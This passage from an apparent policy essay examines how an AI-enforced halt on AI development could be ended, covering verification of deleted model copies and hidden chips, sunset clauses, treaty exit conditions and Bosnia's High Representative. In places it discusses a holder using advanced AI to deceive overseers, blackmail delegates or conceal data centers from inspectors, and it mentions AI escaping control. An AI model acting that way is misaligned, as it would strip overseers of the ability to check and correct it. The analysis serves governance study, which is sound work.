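Better deletion records can't prove that no copies remain. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) presents a method for removing the influence of particular training data from a language model, with an auditable record of each step. The record can establish that the data are gone from the store used to repeat the training, but not from backups, caches or other copies. A holder's certificate of deletion would have the same weakness, however good the cryptography, because it couldn't cover copies that nobody presented for inspection.

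Chips are easier to check. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of enforcement methods, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) separate three tasks: preventing misuse of chips in monitored facilities, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to be technically manageable. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building, and very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Finding hidden chips is harder. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in their figures to an owning company, and they estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

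Larger sites are easier for inspectors to find. A facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually recognize. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One automated search of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected if its owner actively concealed it.

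Power records have limits too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that some naval reactors produce power on that scale, so a state could run that many chips without using the public grid. Developers can also spread training over many small sites, which weakens several detection methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip could still work in that case.

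Running a hidden copy takes much less hardware than training a new model. Thirteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can just about hold a one-terabyte model, and that is fewer than the sixteen that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored. One copy on sixteen chips would do far less work than thousands of copies in large data centers, so it wouldn't restore a former holder's power. But it would let the former holder skip the training run, the step inspectors are most likely to notice. Since nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, the better safeguard is probably to deny the former holder enough chips to make a copy useful.

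Remembered methods are even harder to check. Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal that researchers are working on something forbidden, but can't make the researchers forget how to do it. The holder could give up its advantage by publishing its methods, but that would teach the world to build the systems the halt exists to prevent.

It also matters who does the checking. The inspectorate that checked South Africa's disarmament already existed and didn't depend on South Africa for anything. During the intervention, the holder itself would probably run the satellites, the chip registry and the interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who should operate such a system. If the holder still operates it, the only people who could notice a hidden data center work for the data center's owner, so D has no upper limit.

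### When the people stay

A company could transfer its office, its AI and its data centers to a new treaty organization and still keep its power. Suppose the organization needs 300 people to run the system and hires them from the company, because nobody else has any experience with it. Power has moved to the organization only if these staff follow its orders even when the company's founder opposes them. If they follow the founder instead, the company still has the power. If they ignore both, they hold the power themselves, though nobody appointed them.

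Before there is a dispute, outsiders can find out whether the staff are replaceable, but not whether they are loyal. If the organization could dismiss the fifty most senior people and keep the halt running with others, the company has probably relinquished its power. If dismissing them would end the halt, they can veto anything the organization does.

South Africa also relied on insiders, since the engineers at the bomb factory dismantled the weapons. They handled the uranium carefully, and Wynand Mouton, an independent physicist, audited its return. Nobody comparable oversaw the destruction of the other parts, and Kelley calls that work haphazard. The engineers also paid little attention to computer codes. Mouton's audit may explain why the uranium was handled more carefully, but the uranium was also the part everyone cared about most.

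Suppose a holder deletes every copy of its AI but keeps the only team able to rebuild it. If the system took two years to build and the team remembers what worked, the team might need six months to rebuild it, while everyone else might need a decade. If the holder still has a large data center, the deletion sets it back six months. If somebody else controls the chips, the team has nowhere to train a model and R could be very long.

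That protection weakens if the team keeps improving its methods. If rebuilding the AI in a reasonable time takes 10,000 chips and that number halves every year, the team will need only 1,250 after three years. Satellites that would usually have found the larger site would probably miss the smaller one.

Breaking up the team has its own risks. South Africa's weapons specialists had to find new jobs quickly. Kelley thinks the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, which supplied nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, may have benefited from work at the old bomb factory at a time when underemployed engineers were looking for jobs. One team in a known building is much easier to watch than a hundred people with new employers, so it may be safer for the recipient to employ the team and control its access to chips. The former holder's staff would then work inside the successor body, which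 would have to be able to run the halt without them.

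## Sunset clauses and how often emergency powers expire

The most common way to make a power temporary is to put an end date in the law that grants it. A *sunset clause* ends the power on that date unless its supporters renew it.

A sunset clause changes what happens when nobody acts. Suppose an American president wants to keep a power that has no end date. Congress can vote to repeal it, but the president can veto the repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Thirty-four loyal senators out of a hundred are therefore enough to preserve the power. Under a sunset clause, the power lapses unless a majority of each house votes to keep it, so legislators who are undecided or would rather not vote count against the power instead of for it.

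A sunset clause works only if the body that votes on renewal is able to refuse and the holder of the powers obeys the result. That body also needs information it can trust, because a legislature that hears only from the holder will probably be told that the danger continues. The clause itself provides none of these conditions, and when emergency powers have failed to expire, at least one of them has usually been missing.

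### Ackerman's escalator

The most careful design for a sunset clause comes from Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale who worried about what governments would do after more terrorist attacks like those of September 2001. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes letting the executive act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for at most two if it isn't. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the votes, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. Once an emergency had lapsed, the threshold for declaring another would fall by the same steps, so a government couldn't return to a simple majority by letting the emergency end and declaring it again the next day.

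In a legislature of 100, a government with 58 seats could win the first vote alone. It would need two opposition votes to win the second, twelve for the third and twenty-two for each vote after that. This gives the government a reason to use its powers carefully from the start. Ackerman also expected the schedule to help legislators who dislike the emergency but are afraid to look weak just after an attack, because they could vote for it twice and then oppose extending it further.

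Ackerman preferred this to a hard limit. Poland's constitution, for example, allows an emergency of ninety days and one extension of sixty, after which it must end even if the crisis continues. He thought governments would be tempted to break the law when a crisis outlasted such a limit.

The scheme also requires that legislators be informed before they vote, which most sunset clauses neglect. Opposition parties would hold most seats on the oversight committees and supply the chair, whom the governing party could choose from three nominees. The executive would have to give the committees complete and immediate access to its documents, and the committees would report to the legislature before each vote.

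In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, a reply to Ackerman, the American law professors Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge (2004) object to having a separate constitution for bad times. They criticize talk of leaving the Constitution behind until the danger has passed, and they complain that Ackerman's scheme is vague. As with Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, the executive will usually end up deciding what vague limits mean.

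Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who think courts and legislatures should mostly defer to the executive in a crisis, doubt that a statute can restrain it at all. In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2011) applied this doubt to Ackerman's escalator. He argued that if legislators panic and give in to the executive as readily as Ackerman fears, they will also set the escalator aside when it gets in the way. A legislature could guard against this by adopting the rule in calm times and putting it in the constitution, where a panicking majority can't easily repeal it. But a government can avoid even a constitutional rule by using a different power. South Africa's constitution has a small escalator, which requires a 60 percent vote for every extension of a state of emergency after the first. During the pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute,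 and a minister extended it month by month for two years without any vote in parliament.

The escalator would also make a long AI-enforced halt hard to sustain. Ackerman designed it for terrorism, which he did not consider a threat to the survival of Western democracies, and he wanted it to put every emergency "on the path to extinction". A twenty-year halt would contain 120 two-month periods, and each from the fourth onward would need 80 percent approval. If each of those 117 votes had a 98 percent chance of passing, the chance that all of them passed would be about 9 percent. In a council of states, just over a fifth of the members could end the halt, and they might be the ones who most want to resume the race.

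### Annual renewal in the United States

American law has had a general sunset clause for emergencies since 1976. A Senate committee had found four old emergencies still in force. The oldest, as the journalist Becky Little recounts, was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. The committee also found about 470 federal provisions that gave the executive extraordinary powers during an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act, which ended the four emergencies and made every new one lapse after a year unless renewed.

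However, the Act lets the president renew an emergency by publishing a notice and sending it to Congress. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies up to June 2026. At least 47 were still in force, going by the status given for each. Presidents had revoked 32, though in several cases they replaced the emergency with a new one on much the same subject. Congress had ended one, the COVID-19 emergency, in 2023. The list describes only one as having expired under the Act, an emergency from 2000 that protected Russian property connected with uranium from nuclear weapons. By the time it lapsed in 2013, President Obama had already declared another protecting the same property. Four more, including one over swine flu in 2009, appear never to have been renewed or ended, and presumably lapsed because they were forgotten.

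The oldest US national emergency still in force concerns Iran. President Carter declared it on 14 November 1979, ten days after students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), dated 3 November, renewed the emergency for another year because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries were still implementing their 1981 agreements. A second Iranian emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of a badly timed renewal, according to the Brennan Center. It continued after President Trump renewed it.

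The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses that the president couldn't veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against this kind of vote, and Congress then amended the Act so that the president can veto a resolution ending an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency President Trump declared on the Mexican border to pay for a wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override him. A president can therefore renew an emergency alone, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end it against the president's will.

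Nearly all the emergencies on the list rest on a law that allows economic sanctions, and Congress might well have renewed most of them if asked, so these figures don't show that presidents have abused their powers 47 times. But a sunset clause has almost no effect on how long a holder keeps a power if the holder can renew it with only their own signature. The same would be true if a company promised to end its AI-enforced halt after a year "unless the danger persists" but was itself the judge of the danger.

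### Powers against terrorism

Legislatures have done somewhat better at ending emergency powers when renewal required their own votes. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, put a four-year limit on sixteen of its surveillance provisions. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. It kept end dates for the other two, which covered court orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress renewed these two nine times, once after letting them lapse for a day in June 2015. They lapsed again on 15 March 2020. The Senate later passed a bill to restore them, but the House dropped it after President Trump, angry about the surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. The government could still use the provisions in investigations that had begun before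 they lapsed.

Congress could refuse renewal throughout this period, but for years many of its members didn't know what they were renewing. The government had secretly interpreted the business-records provision as allowing it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Two senators who knew this warned in 2011 that the public would be shocked, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining why. Congress extended the provision that year for another four years. After Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the program in 2013, Congress used the next deadline to ban bulk collection. The sunset clause was useful because it guaranteed a vote, but many members could cast an informed vote only after the leak.

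In November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was due to expire after six months. Parliament then renewed or re-enacted the powers for a quarter of a century, until a permanent law replaced them in 2000. It could legally have refused, but the government normally controlled the House of Commons, so most MPs had little political reason to vote against renewal.

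Canada's parliament refused to extend two powers in 2007, which required an opposition able to outvote the government and a government that accepted the result. Parliament had adopted the powers, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning before a judge, in 2001 with a limit of about five years. In February 2007 a minority government asked for three more years, and the opposition parties voted the extension down by 159 to 124. A later parliament restored both powers in 2013, which a sunset clause ought to allow if people come to think they need a power again.

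### The Enabling Act

The German Enabling Act of 1933 had a four-year limit, and Hitler ruled under it for twelve years.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 at the head of a coalition. On 28 February, the day after a fire destroyed the chamber of the Reichstag, the German parliament, President Hindenburg suspended civil liberties by decree, and the police began arresting Communists. At the election on 5 March, the Nazis won 288 of 647 seats and their conservative allies won 52. Together they had a majority, but not the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. The government nevertheless asked the Reichstag for a law that would let the cabinet legislate on its own, even against the constitution.

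The Reichstag voted on 23 March in an opera house, with Nazi stormtroopers in the building. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend because they were in prison, in hiding or abroad, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were also missing. The Nazis had changed the rules so that deputies absent without an accepted excuse counted as present, so the opposition could not block the vote by staying away. The Catholic Centre Party voted in favor, partly because of promises Hitler made aloud but never put in writing. The law passed by 444 votes to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against it.

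On paper the Act had several safeguards. It would lapse on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced the present one. The cabinet's laws could not abolish the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, which represented the German states, and the president kept his powers. Precedent was also reassuring, since the Reichstag had passed two enabling acts with similar end dates during the hyperinflation of 1923, and both had lapsed within months.

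By mid-July 1933 the Nazi Party was the only legal party in Germany, and in November voters chose a new Reichstag from a single list. The government abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934. When Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over the president's powers. The Reichstag was the only protected institution left, and its role was by then ceremonial. In January 1937 it extended the Act for four years, and in January 1939 it extended it to May 1943. On 10 May 1943 Hitler extended the powers indefinitely by decree and said he would obtain the Reichstag's confirmation later. The Allied occupation authorities repealed the Act in September 1945.

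In 1937 and 1939, the sunset clause operated as its text required. The power would have lapsed without a vote, and the vote took place. But the regime had already used that power to destroy any body that could refuse to renew it. By 1943 Hitler no longer observed the third condition, obedience to the vote, but this made no difference because no body was left that could refuse.

A term therefore has to be shorter than the time the holder needs to take over the body that votes on renewal. The Nazis took over the Reichstag in less than four months, and the Act's term was four years. Under Ackerman's schedule, the second vote would have come in late May 1933, when Social Democrats could still sit in the Reichstag, and the third in late July, when they couldn't. Only the May vote might have mattered, and the deputies would have cast it under the same threats as the first. A holder with advanced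 AI might work faster than the Nazis did by blackmailing or persuading delegates one at a time, possibly without anyone noticing.

### What usually happens under an emergency

The Enabling Act is an extreme case. Political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied states of emergency more broadly, across sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. They describe their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used expert ratings of each country's institutions to find 54 cases in which democracy had eroded substantially or broken down, combined these with records of declared emergencies, and accounted for other influences such as economic development and inequality. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) reports that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

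This is a relative risk. If, for example, a democracy normally had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 percent, and most emergencies would still pass without a decline. The estimate also depends on the details of the analysis, since *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, put the increase at 59 percent. A study of this kind also can't easily separate the effects of an emergency from the effects of whatever caused it. A coup attempt can damage a democracy on its own, and a leader who already wants more power is more likely to declare an emergency. *When Democracy has a Fever* acknowledges this by describing emergencies as a possible symptom of democratic illness and as something that may make it worse.

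Turkey fits both descriptions. After the failed coup of July 2016, President Erdoğan's government used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 140,000 people from their jobs and jailed more than 40,000, according to Good Authority. The emergency had a three-month limit, but parliament, where the president's supporters had a majority, renewed it seven times. When it ended in 2018, parliament wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. An emergency can expire while much of the power survives, as happened with the fourteen PATRIOT Act provisions that Congress made permanent.

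The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt score constitutions on how hard it is to declare an emergency and how much power the executive gains from one. In earlier work, summarized in *This time is different?* (2021), they found that governments declare emergencies more often where doing so is easier, and that more people die in natural disasters where the constitution gives the executive more emergency power, even after allowing for the number of people affected. The extra power may not cause these deaths. For example, weak states might both write such constitutions and handle disasters badly. But the correlation gives no support to the idea that more power helps executives save lives.

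They also studied the larger case of the pandemic, when 99 governments had declared an emergency by 10 May 2020. They concluded that political incentives largely explained the pattern, as in earlier emergencies, and that many governments had used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the press. Several governments also prevented the vote that was supposed to check them. Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, then argued that the ban kept parliament from meeting, so parliament did not confirm the emergency as the constitution required. Other governments avoided declaring an emergency. Argentina's president instead issued some fifty emergency decrees, and India's government locked down the country without involving parliament.

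Governments also break the rules outright. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 declarations and judged 115 (about 13 percent) unlawful. Violations were more likely under autocratic governments than democratic ones, and more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the emergency. Stricter approval rules can therefore lead to more violations as well as more restraint, which is roughly what Ackerman feared from Poland's hard limit.

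### When the holder outmatches the voters

In the clearest successes, Canada in 2007 and the United States in 2020, the government needed other people's cooperation each time it wanted to use the power. After the American provisions lapsed, an FBI agent opening a new case could no longer obtain a business-records order on the old terms, because a judge would have refused to sign it. Compliance therefore didn't depend on the good character of the agent or the president. A holder that can enforce a halt with its own AI may not need a judge's signature or money from a legislature.

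Of the three conditions, trustworthy information has the best chance of surviving such an imbalance. A council of states could have its own inspectors and technical staff in place before the intervention starts, with the kind of access Ackerman wanted for opposition committees. It might also have its own AI to check the holder's claims. But if the holder keeps improving its system while the halt stops everyone else from improving theirs, the council will gradually lose the ability to tell whether the holder is deceiving it.

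A body that can refuse renewal is harder to preserve. Fear of whoever holds the powers and fear of a renewed race would taint any approval given after the intervention, and they would affect every renewal vote too. Delegates can only refuse sensibly if another institution is ready to take over enforcement, so the vote has to let them choose a different holder as well as keep the present one or have none.

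The remaining question is whether the holder will obey. A council that controls the chips or the AI can enforce a refusal, but then the holder isn't really more powerful than the council. Without that control, the holder will give up power on the appointed day only if it chooses to or its own people force it to.

A sunset clause could still help with the second possibility. It gives employees, soldiers and other governments a publicly known date after which the holder's orders have no legal basis, so people who might hesitate to resist alone can expect others to resist at the same time. The Nazi government presumably renewed the Enabling Act in 1937 because judges and civil servants still cared whether its laws were valid. A holder has fewer people to satisfy as it gives more of their work to its AI.

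## Ending on a fixed date, on a condition, or on both

Under *fixed-date termination*, the mandate ends on a date chosen before anyone knows how long the danger will last. Anyone can check whether the date has come, but AI may still be as dangerous as it was when the mandate began. Under *condition-based termination*, the mandate ends when somebody judges that a stated condition holds, for example that researchers know how to keep very capable AI under control. This can tie the mandate's end to the danger itself, but whoever judges the condition may be wrong or may put off the decision for decades.

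### How treaties end

Treaties are the closest precedent for a halt that several states enforce together. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit clauses of nine treaties on weapons and the environment. None of the treaties includes a condition for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. The exit clauses mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

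Some of the nine had an end date. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, ran for ten years, and the two governments extended it once by five. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty has since expired, although both countries still have nuclear weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound its members until the end of 1936. Any member could end it for everyone on or after that date by giving two years' notice, without explanation, and Japan gave notice early enough to end it on that date. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent.

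The NPT also lets a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The notice period is three months, although Finke gives six. North Korea used this clause in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and used it again in 2003. Many other members still don't recognize the withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause. Such clauses let each state decide whether its own reasons are good enough. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is stricter, because a member at war can't leave until the war ends, but no state with nuclear weapons has signed it.

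Governments therefore have almost no practice in agreeing on when a danger has passed, perhaps partly because they never needed to. Hardly anyone expects biological weapons to become safe, so they can be banned forever with little loss. But many people expect great benefits from advanced AI and will want to know when they can have them.

### Finke's four tests

Finke has in mind a treaty much like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. Its members would raise the cap in steps, each time some condition was met, until it no longer restricted anyone.

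Finke judges possible conditions by four desiderata. *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy its wording without reducing the risk. *Verifiability* is how clearly everyone can see whether the condition holds. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom a member keeps to leave if it changes its mind, and *precedent* is whether earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The grades for seven kinds of condition are:

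| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events, as judged by one member | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
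| One AI project for the whole world | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| A condition that members will write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. A date scores badly on accuracy, partly because people react to it. Developers who expect the limits to lapse would spend the last years preparing to race, and everyone with an interest in the outcome would know exactly when to lobby. Incidents are easy to count, but somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause one on purpose, and a decade without incidents while systems are weak is poor evidence of how strong systems would behave.

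Preparedness, the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Finke suggests that a council of experts could judge it, but deciding what to ask them is hard. If they estimate the overall chance of a catastrophe, some governments will think them too cautious or too relaxed, or will disagree about how much unemployment matters compared with AI escaping control. Narrower technical tests are easier to agree on, but also easier to pass without being safe. In one test of misuse safeguards that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful answers to ten questions, and nobody succeeded on all ten. When anyone could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

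Finke therefore recommends writing the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years while its members set up a new organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic changes to society. If the members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose the notice period by imagining a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so the members would have time to stay ahead. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal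 clause.

This is a reasonable response to ignorance, since people should know more about AI risk after five years of a halt than they do now. But Finke couldn't grade this option on accuracy, the most important of the four desiderata, because its accuracy depends on what the new organization proposes. The members also have to accept the proposal, which protects them from conditions that are far too lax or too strict but lets a member that wants to resume the race refuse everything until the deadline. To prevent this, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide for all.

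Finke also assumes that no member can physically stop another from developing AI, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations. After an intervention, the holder can stop anyone, so a country could give four months' notice and still have no working data centers when the four months are over.

### Waiting for agreement that AI is safe

Other proposals set no end date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls on governments to prohibit the development of AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably.

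Both requirements protect against lifting the ban too early, but neither obliges anyone to lift it once both are met. That is fine for a petition but would be a serious gap in a holder's mandate. The second requirement is unusual because it gives a say to the people who would bear the risk, and no technical result can satisfy it. It would also need to be defined in much more detail, since a poll might find support in one country and opposition in the next. A holder with advanced AI might also be able to keep people afraid indefinitely.

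Scher and colleagues intend their draft agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four conditions for lifting its restrictions, though they regard the details as open to debate:

- Alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligent AI work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems.
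- A globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment, the concentration of power or the balance between states. Scher and colleagues think a halt of about five years could substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if they later thought it safe. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council governing the agreement, so the two countries with the strongest AI industries would probably decide when the danger had passed.

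Some readers complained that the draft has no exit plan. They preferred slowing AI development and supervising it closely to stopping it. One critic worried most that a halt lasting decades could break down, for example because a country suddenly pulled out. This critic attributed the lack of an exit plan to the draft's limits on AI research. The critic argued that the limits would also slow the safety research any exit depends on, because researchers need capable AI systems both as assistants and as things to study. A defender of the draft replied that the governing body could change the rules once developers produced credible safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). The defender thought that being more specific now would mean pretending to know what later decision-makers will know better. Researchers who needed more computing power could ask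 for it, and an independent panel could check whether they needed it. The critic answered that a body approving AI development in this way would be doing what the critics had already proposed.

The defender is right that a body with the power to change the rules can end the halt, but nothing obliges it to do so by any particular date. The objection about research is harder to answer because it implies that the halt delays its own end. The first of the four conditions makes this problem worse, since alignment researchers can build a record only on systems they are allowed to have.

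Some people think that certain restrictions should never end. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as advising humanity never to develop AI above certain levels of capability. A treaty with that aim would have no exit clause, like the Charter of the United Nations. Under the general law of treaties, all the members could still agree to end it. One member couldn't normally leave alone, unless the members had meant to allow it, the nature of the treaty implied it, or circumstances had changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw.

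Anyone who wants such a ban to be permanent has a particular reason to give the holder's mandate its own end point, because a mandate that lasts as long as the ban would never end.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers will eventually solve the safety problem, with a constant hazard rate of 10 percent a year. The chance that it is still unsolved after *t* years is then e^(−0.1*t*), and the average wait is ten years. A mandate with a limit of *L* years expires too early with probability e^(−0.1*L*). If researchers succeed before the limit, the mandate stays in force longer than needed. The average excess, counting cases without any as zero, is *L* − 10(1 − e^(−0.1*L*)) years.

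| Limit | Chance of expiring too early | Average overstay, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 61% | 1.1 years |
| 10 years | 37% | 3.7 years |
| 20 years | 14% | 11.4 years |
| 46 years | 1% | 36 years |

A limit equal to the average wait therefore fails more than a third of the time. Reducing the failure rate to one in a hundred requires a limit of 46 years, most of which will be unnecessary. Goertzel's AI Nanny, with its 200-year limit, would almost never leave too early, but in this model it would overstay by about 190 years.

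The mandate could instead end when a judge, who reviews the evidence once a year, finds that the problem is solved. A judge who never makes a mistake would end it at the first review after the solution, about six months later on average. A cautious judge with only a 0.2 probability of recognizing the solution at each review would take five reviews on average, so the mandate would outlast the solution by about four and a half years. This is slightly worse than the average overstay under the ten-year limit, but the halt no longer ends before the problem is solved. If the judge never certifies success, the mandate becomes permanent.

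A judge can also certify success too early. If the judge has a 2 percent chance of doing so at each review while the problem is unsolved, the chance that the halt ends too early is about 16 percent. At slightly over 6 percent per review, the judge is as likely as the ten-year limit to end the halt too early. A condition is therefore safer than a date only if the judge stays fairly reliable, year after year, under pressure from everybody who wants to build AI.

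The halt might also collapse before any certification. One critic of the draft agreement said that such halts often broke down in war games. If the yearly rate of collapse is 5 percent, the halt has a one-in-three chance of collapsing before researchers solve the problem. If the restrictions on research also halve the rate of progress, that chance rises to one in two.

Nobody knows the real rate, and it may be zero. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance at the start that the problem has no solution. After ten years without success, that chance has risen to about 40 percent, and after twenty years to about 65 percent. By then, a judge who keeps refusing to certify success may be too cautious, may be serving the holder, or may be right. People living under the halt would find it very hard to tell which.

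### Bosnia's High Representative

An international office in Bosnia and Herzegovina has had conditions for its closure since 2008, and they are still unmet. The Dayton Peace Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, created the Office of the High Representative to oversee the peace. Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) explains that the High Representative can use the "Bonn powers" to impose laws and remove public officials. The Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council, a group of outside states and organizations, chooses the High Representative. The office has far less power than the holder of an AI-enforced halt would have, but outsiders gave it exceptional authority to keep a danger from returning, and they have always described its job as temporary.

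The office once had a date. Its transition was supposed to finish in June 2008, but in February of that year the Steering Board replaced the date with conditions, according to Agence Europe's *International community no longer sets date but conditions for closure of Office* (2008). The Peace Implementation Council (2008) set five objectives for Bosnia's authorities:

- divide public property between the state and the lower levels of government;
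- settle the ownership of military property;
- carry out an arbitration ruling on the disputed district of Brčko;
- make public finances sustainable;
- entrench the rule of law.

There were two further conditions. Bosnia had to sign an agreement that would bring it closer to European Union membership, and the Steering Board had to assess the situation in the country positively, based on full compliance with the Dayton agreement. The list is now known as the "5+2" agenda.

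The list mixes conditions that anyone can check with conditions that depend on opinion. To show that the rule of law was entrenched, Bosnia had to adopt two strategies and pass a law on foreigners and asylum. These steps are easy to verify, but a country can adopt a strategy and then ignore it. The division of property had to be "acceptable and sustainable", but the list didn't specify who had to find it acceptable. The final condition lets the Steering Board keep the office open even if Bosnia meets all the others.

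The office also did much to set the terms of its own closure. The Steering Board took the objectives from the office's work plan, endorsed the High Representative's recommendations, and asked the office to monitor progress. A holder of AI-enforced power would be in much the same position if it proposed its own ending conditions and then reported on whether they were met.

Nearly nineteen years later, the office is still open. The OHR, as it is usually known, acknowledges some progress and blames the rest on chronic disagreement among Bosnia's main parties. This is plausible, but the agenda made their disagreement matter more by requiring them to settle things together. Any party that benefits from the office's presence can keep it there by refusing to compromise. A party that wants the office gone may also refuse, because it doesn't accept that it should have to earn the closure. The government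 of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of the country, takes roughly this view. According to RTRS's *Влада Српске*, the government told the United Nations Security Council in October 2026 that the agenda had no legal basis or legitimacy, since the office had drawn it up and a self-appointed group of states had backed it.

The office has no permanent head at the moment. High Representative Christian Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, and BSS's *US, Europeans fail to agree on new diplomat overseeing Bosnia peace deal* (2026) reported in June that American and European officials couldn't agree on a successor. The American diplomat Louis Crishock has run the office as acting High Representative since 1 July. Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026) reports that the Steering Board had planned to name a successor by 14 July, and that the 5+2 agenda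 is still the precondition for closure. Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026) reports that on 2 December Crishock said he would stay until the Board chose a successor, and again urged parliament to pass a law on state property, the issue that came first on the 2008 list of objectives.

Russia wants the office to close immediately and without further conditions, as its ambassador told the Security Council on 30 October, according to Klix.ba's *Ruski predstavnik u UN-u* (2026). It can't force this, because the office stays open by default. The European Union's peacekeeping force in Bosnia, by contrast, is authorized for only a year at a time. The Security Council was due to vote on another twelve months that same day, as Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026) reported. Russia could end the authorization alone by vetoing a renewal, yet the Council has kept renewing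 it, unanimously in 2025. In Bosnia, neither the fixed date nor the conditions have led to an early exit, but the date has given the states that object a regular vote on whether the force stays.

None of this proves that the office should have closed in 2008. Its closure might have brought back the conflict it exists to prevent, and there is no way to test that. In October 2026 Slobodna Bosna's *VIJEĆE SIGURNOSTI UN-a O BiH* (2026) suggested that the office seemed to be nearing closure, although European states still wanted a High Representative with a strong mandate. If it does close soon, it may well close before the property law is written, because its sponsors have lost interest or fallen out with each other.

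### Using both, and choosing the judge

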